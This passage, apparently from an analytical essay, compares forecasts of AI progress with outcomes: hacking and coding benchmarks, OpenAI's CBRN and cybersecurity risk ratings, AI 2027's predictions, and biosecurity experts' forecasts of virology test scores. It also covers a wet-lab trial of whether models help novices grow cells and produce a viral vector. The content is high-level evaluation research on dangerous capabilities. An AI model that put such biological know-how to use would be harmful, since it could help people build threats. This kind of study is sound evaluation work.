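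A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many expected companies to hold back high scores for fear of scrutiny. Others said the tasks were very hard, without trying to extend the existing trend.

A forecast near 62% can be explained without either reason. A month after the survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves that gave 55% and 66% for January 2026, and those curves did not include any effect of a company's fear of scrutiny. They also extended the existing trend, which these respondents had failed to do, and were still far too low. The respondents' reasons may have shaped individual answers, but an ordinary extrapolation from the scores available in early 2025 would have missed by about as much.

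The comparison also suggests that ignorance of reasoning models was not the main cause. Pimpale and colleagues used almost no reasoning models, while every survey respondent could take them into account and about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters had heard about o3, yet the two approaches gave nearly the same answer. Knowing about reasoning models had led people to expect high scores in programming, but apparently few expected them in hacking.

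The AI Futures Project's staff, who expected fast progress everywhere, were an exception. They did particularly well compared with other respondents on Cybench, which tests hacking. Their worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research.

### The risk ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise each of its four risk ratings by the end of 2025.

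| Category | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Category removed |
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |

Epoch counted the CBRN forecast as a miss, though a single event that respondents gave a 30% chance is weak evidence of a mistake.

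The respondents who gave reasons had mostly doubted that models could help anyone enough to reach High. Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, a model could reach that level by helping either experts or novices. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with novel threats, and Epoch thought they were right. But they also doubted that models would meaningfully help people without expertise, and Epoch judged that GPT-5.2 had met the condition for helping novices. Biosecurity specialists had similar doubts in a separate survey.

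Expected secrecy may also have lowered the CBRN forecast. Epoch thought it could explain only a small part, because OpenAI would have had the same reason to hold down all four ratings. But OpenAI had promised to release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, so moving from Medium to High had consequences that moving from Low to Medium did not. Respondents gave both Low-to-Medium steps at least 60% and both Medium-to-High steps 40% or less. The forecast for persuasion, which has nothing to do with biology, was only ten points higher than the one for CBRN. Much of the low CBRN forecast may therefore reflect how hard High seemed to reach in any category.

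In May 2025, AI Digest mistakenly wrote that o1-preview's starting ratings had been Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated it Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity, and Epoch's table of the survey results lists the same ratings. The survey questions also fit OpenAI's ratings, since they asked whether the cybersecurity rating would rise to Medium. If respondents saw the reversed ratings, some may have thought that CBRN had to rise two levels, which would have lowered their forecasts. But AI Digest may have made the mistake only when it wrote up the results.

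The result was uncertain for months. After OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, AI Digest said it would resolve the CBRN question as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked biological and chemical risks differently. AI Digest eventually resolved the question as yes, after OpenAI had treated several models as High in biology. If it had kept to its original plan, the survey would contain no miss on biology.

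Other forecasters gave similar odds. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), nine people put the chance at 40%.

OpenAI's other two increases came quickly, with o3-mini reaching Medium for autonomy in January 2025 and deep research reaching Medium for cybersecurity soon afterwards. Both are reasoning systems. Respondents had thought each increase more likely than not, so they had anticipated the direction of change in the ratings most closely tied to programming and computer use. Their CBRN forecast was lower because they had doubts about novices and about the High rating, and o3's success in mathematics gave little reason to drop either doubt.

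### Whether later forecasts improved

By spring 2025 reasoning models were ordinary products, so later forecasts test how well people judged the speed of progress when they already knew about these models. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the first part of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that describes AI development month by month. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Two of its reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), compare forecasts with early results. Cotra published new forecasts in January 2026.

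| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Institute's expert panel | November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
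| Cotra | January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 162.5 in June |
| Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |

The errors go in both directions. *AI 2027* expected SWE-bench scores to rise from 72% to 85% in a few months, but they barely moved. The AI Futures Project estimated that, across the scenario's numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A different way of averaging gives 75% or 84%, mainly because it gives more weight to predictions about computing power, which were close to target. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

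The forecast for time horizons is harder to grade because the published graph contained an error. Actual time horizons grew 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's pace of AI progress.

The expert panel greatly underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. Its median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was 1.1 below that score in log-odds, as large an error as the one on Cybench a year earlier. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the score comes from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and no earlier model had solved more than one. With so few problems, the score has a standard error of about 12 points, but the question asks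 for the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or higher.

These experts made their forecasts more than a year after o1-preview came out, so they must have known about reasoning models. Competition programming is also one of the areas where reasoning training was already known to help most. They still underestimated how fast the models would keep improving.

The panel's forecast for time horizons suggests how such an error can arise. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019. Since o1-preview, however, the 80% horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months, which would give six hours by the end of the year. Someone who trusted the long-run trend over the recent one would get the experts' number.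 While the survey was still open, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at just over three hours, so most of the growth the experts expected by the end of December had already happened.

Cotra made a similar choice and soon regretted it. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. She calculated that the trend since 2019 would give a little under 20 hours by December, and raised her forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that she raised her guess to more than 100 hours after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours in February. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, her January forecast implied a doubling time of just under six months, and the new one implies about three.

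The new measurement was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few long tasks and METR had estimated rather than measured how long people need for many of them. Cotra, who now works at METR, put more weight on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She also doubted that anyone could build tasks fast enough to measure horizons at the end of the year. If she is right, nobody will be able to score her forecast properly.

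Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure, was much closer than her forecast for long software tasks, made on the same day, which was too low. She expected the index to rise by about 15 points during 2026, and by June it had risen by about half that. A general misjudgement of AI progress would have affected both forecasts, so something specific to long tasks probably caused the difference. Small gains in reliability would produce this pattern, because they raise success on long tasks more than on short ones.

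In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten other predictions. For each of five fields, Cotra had named one task that AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. Two of the five easier tasks were clearly done, as AI systems had finished Pokémon games and several had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third, making a simple story-based game, was probably done. Of the five harder tasks, only publishing original mathematics was close. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that AI could write a good enough paper on its own. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

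Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number reached is less striking, since she had expected AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. She also relied heavily on two AI models to check the evidence. The differences between fields are more informative than the overall pace. AI was clearly ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but about on schedule in logistics and video. Reasoning training has always helped most in mathematics, so she may have allowed for reasoning models and still underestimated how much the training would improve their mathematics.

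Cotra was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark in 2025, then too pessimistic about several measures in 2026. Staff at the AI Futures Project also pushed back their expected dates for major milestones during 2025, then brought them forward again in early 2026. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's revised test and results from newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

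These changes of mind were about how fast scores were rising and, later, how much AI was helping with AI research. Nobody in either group stopped believing in 2025 that reasoning training works, or learned it in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as productive at coding, and four times as productive seven months later. METR's study of a similar effect found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Forecasters who disagree this much about the present will disagree about next year even if they understand how developers train the models.

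Few later forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been scored. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 a leading model would be a good hacker and could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The AI Futures Project judged the biological prediction on track because OpenAI had raised its rating to High and Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards. It found models strong at helping people to hack, but wasn't sure how well they could hack on their own. The project was grading its own work, and the predictions had no numbers. By April 2025 OpenAI had said publicly that its models were close to the High threshold in biology, so the biological prediction was easier to make than the forecast AI Digest's respondents had faced four months earlier.

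The scenario was written by people who fully expected reasoning models to keep improving. It was about right on the change in biology ratings but too optimistic about scores on a programming test, even though programming is much closer to the models' strengths.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Its forecasts run to the end of 2026, so they can't be fully scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has meanwhile turned to the harm AI might cause. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Those forecasts will be easy to check, but many panellists expected the increase to come from deepfakes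 and personalised scams, so an accurate forecast of losses would be weak evidence of how well anyone had predicted models' ability to break into computers.

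## Why biosecurity experts' forecasts missed

While AI Digest was running its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the virology troubleshooting test. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached that level by the time the institute published its results in July.

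Non-reasoning models had already come close to the team's level before o3, a reasoning model, so reasoning training may explain less of the error of more than five years than it appears to. A later group of experts made the opposite mistake and greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

### The survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Among the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

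The survey was mainly about risk. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which models had gained a particular ability. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team. The generalists gave similar answers.

Respondents also predicted when models would gain each ability, and most experts chose dates between 2030 and 2040. The institute tested the teams of virologists only after seeing these answers. It thinks models have probably also reached a second of the thirteen thresholds, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

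### What respondents could have known

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Reasoning models were already publicly available by then, and OpenAI announced o3 during the survey. The institute's summary doesn't separate early answers from late ones, so there is no before-and-after comparison like the one for AI Digest's survey. The summary also doesn't mention any briefing for respondents on what current models could do.

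Nobody had published a VCT score at the time. According to TIME, respondents didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was testing models for the same ability.

The nearest public figure was o1's 59% on SecureBio's single-answer questions, which OpenAI published on 5 December without a human score. Readers could see that o1 was better than GPT-4o but not how it compared with virologists. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) later gave a human average of 40% for what appears to be the same set. With that figure, respondents could have seen that o1 was well ahead of the average expert.

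OpenAI's report on o1-preview had a similar gap. The model scored 81% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, but as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out, OpenAI didn't mention that human experts using Google had scored about 79%. The test's designers had published that figure, so a careful reader could have compared the two scores.

In December, OpenAI published its comparison of models with human experts on long questions about biological threats. In it, o1 usually beat the experts and GPT-4o was about level with them. The expert answers were good, because OpenAI drew each from the three best written by experts with internet access. If the survey's threshold was similar to this comparison, models had probably reached it before most respondents answered. The respondents would then have been wrong about what models could already do.

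Many specialists may not have been using the models. SecureBio interviewed some of the virologists who had worked on VCT, and almost all expected that a model that did well on such questions would make them much more productive. Yet all of them said they didn't use language models in their work. These virologists were not a sample of the survey's respondents, some of whom had attended workshops on AI. The generalist forecasters also expected a long wait, so specialists' not using the models can't be the whole explanation.

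### How much reasoning models added

When respondents made their forecasts in December 2024, the best model had nearly reached the threshold. SecureBio's published results don't include a VCT score for o1, but its rank against the virologists falls between those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6%, and o3, which scored 43.8%, so about 40% is a reasonable guess. On this estimate, o3 was less than 0.3 ahead of o1 in log-odds, or about six months of progress at the pace seen on the UK AI Security Institute's biology tests.

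Without reasoning models, the best model would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6% in October 2024. o3 matched the top team, so its score is a fair estimate of the threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was 0.43 log-odds below that. Before reasoning models, scores on the British biology questions were rising by 0.4 to 0.6 log-odds a year. At that pace, non-reasoning models would have reached the threshold between July and November 2025.

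By this estimate, reasoning training brought the match forward by three to seven months, out of a total forecasting error of at least five years and eight months. Dating the match from o3's announcement in December 2024 raises the estimate to seven to eleven months, which is still no more than about 15% of the error. The strong form of the common-cause hypothesis requires reasoning training to account for more than half of the error.

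The estimate uses the rate of progress on a different test, and scores on VCT might have risen more slowly. But even if they had risen by 0.1 a year, ordinary models would have reached the threshold in early 2029, before the date most respondents gave. Reasoning models would account for most of the miss only if progress in ordinary models had nearly stopped.

### Two ways to arrive at 2031

Respondents may have underestimated the models or overestimated the virologists. Suppose someone expected the match at the start of 2031, six years after answering. If she expected a steady yearly rise in log-odds, then her belief about the best current model must satisfy

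L(current score) = L(team's score) − 6 × yearly rise

The table shows the current score she must have believed in, for different expectations of the team and of the pace of progress.

| Score she expected from the best team | Current model score, if log-odds rise 0.5 a year | Current model score, if log-odds rise 0.25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (about the true level) | 4% | 15% |
| 60% | 7% | 25% |
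| 80% | 17% | 47% |
| 90% | 31% | 67% |

If she was right about the team, she must have thought models scored at most 15%, which is below the average virologist's 22.1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist in February 2024, so her knowledge of models would have been out of date before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

But if she expected the team to score 90%, she could have been almost right about everything else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true score was close to the 31% in the table, and a rise of 0.5 a year is about the pace before reasoning models. The whole error would come from overestimating the virologists' score. Reasoning models can't have caused that mistake, and none of the three parts of a forecast's error covers it, because all three assume that the forecaster knows the target.

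Respondents could easily have misjudged the team's score, because nobody had measured one yet and SecureBio was itself surprised by how often individual virologists disagreed with the expert consensus. The institute's summary doesn't include respondents' estimates of the models' current scores or the team's score, so we can't tell from the published data how much each mistake contributed.

### A trial in a real laboratory

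VCT measures how well a model answers questions, but making a virus also requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help beginners with that work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The developers' safety filters were off.

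Participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together these resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

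Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

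Models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

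### Forecasts that were too high

Before the results were known, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks.

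The second forecast combines judgements about how hard the work is for beginners and how much models help. In log-odds, the error about beginners is the internet-only result minus the internet-only forecast. The error about help is the actual difference between the two groups minus the forecast difference. The two errors add up to the total error for the group with models.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Error about beginners | Error about help | Total error |
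|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | −1.8 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

The virologists had the largest total error, but most of it came from overestimating what beginners could do alone. They expected less help from models than the superforecasters did. The differences between groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Still, specialists may forget how hard routine laboratory work is for beginners. The trial's designers made a similar mistake, planning for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

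The trial clearly contradicts the forecast for the group with models. The forecast success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes, but there were only four. The trial is much weaker evidence about how much models help. The median forecasts imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of producing a significant result even if models had tripled the odds of success. The forecasters may therefore have been roughly right about how much models help, and wrong mainly about how hard the tasks are.

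### Errors about tests and errors about uplift

The experts in the first survey forecast too little progress, thinking models were years away from a test score they had almost reached. The forecasters in the second forecast too much, expecting people with models to do much better in the laboratory than they did. Habitual caution can't explain both errors. Nor can a failure to anticipate reasoning models, because that should have made both sets of forecasts too low.

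However, the two surveys had different samples, and the second came months after SecureBio published its VCT results. Some respondents may have heard that models were beating virologists and so expected beginners to benefit. AI Digest's respondents made a similar adjustment on FrontierMath, where forecasts went from too low to too high after o3's announcement. The second error may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters typically overestimated the effects that social science experiments would find.

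o3 shows how far a test score and practical help can diverge. It matched the best team on VCT, and it was among the models that participants in the trial could use. VCT's questions come from experts, who know which details of a failed experiment to mention. A beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. SecureBio had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that tutorials and the models themselves could bring beginners to the point where they needed expert advice. Most participants in the trial didn't get that far in eight weeks.

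The first survey's risk estimates suggest that experts treated the test as a close substitute for practical ability. The median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.5% if a model matched the virology team, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, although the second development would be far more dangerous. One defence of these answers is that a model that gives expert-level advice might also help trained biologists, who could do more harm than beginners.

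The second group seems to have given test scores less weight. Its median estimate for an epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first group's starting point, even though o3 had since met the condition that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%, and the second survey used a broader definition that counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without them, which raised the median only to 0.7%. A quarter of respondents gave estimates of 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so comparing the medians of two small groups is only suggestive.

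This distinction also affects forecasts of companies' risk ratings. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company can therefore raise a rating largely because of better test scores. A forecaster who correctly expected little practical help for beginners in the laboratory could still get the rating wrong.

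There are good reasons not to apply the trial's result to 2026, but they don't excuse the forecasts, which were about this trial and the models of mid-2025. Participants used those models, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. Newer models score higher on VCT, and specialised biology tools may avoid some of the errors with DNA sequences. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have changed the result.

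The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the DNA work and let participants practise the tasks separately, so completing the three tasks would not show that someone could set up a laboratory and make a virus from start to finish.

Three months after the first round, the institute told respondents the results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median forecast for the group with models, if the trial were repeated with new models, was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected. Participants count as successful only if they complete all three tasks, so modest improvements on each would multiply. If models raised the success rate on every task by half, the share completing all three could more than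 triple, from 5% to about 17%.
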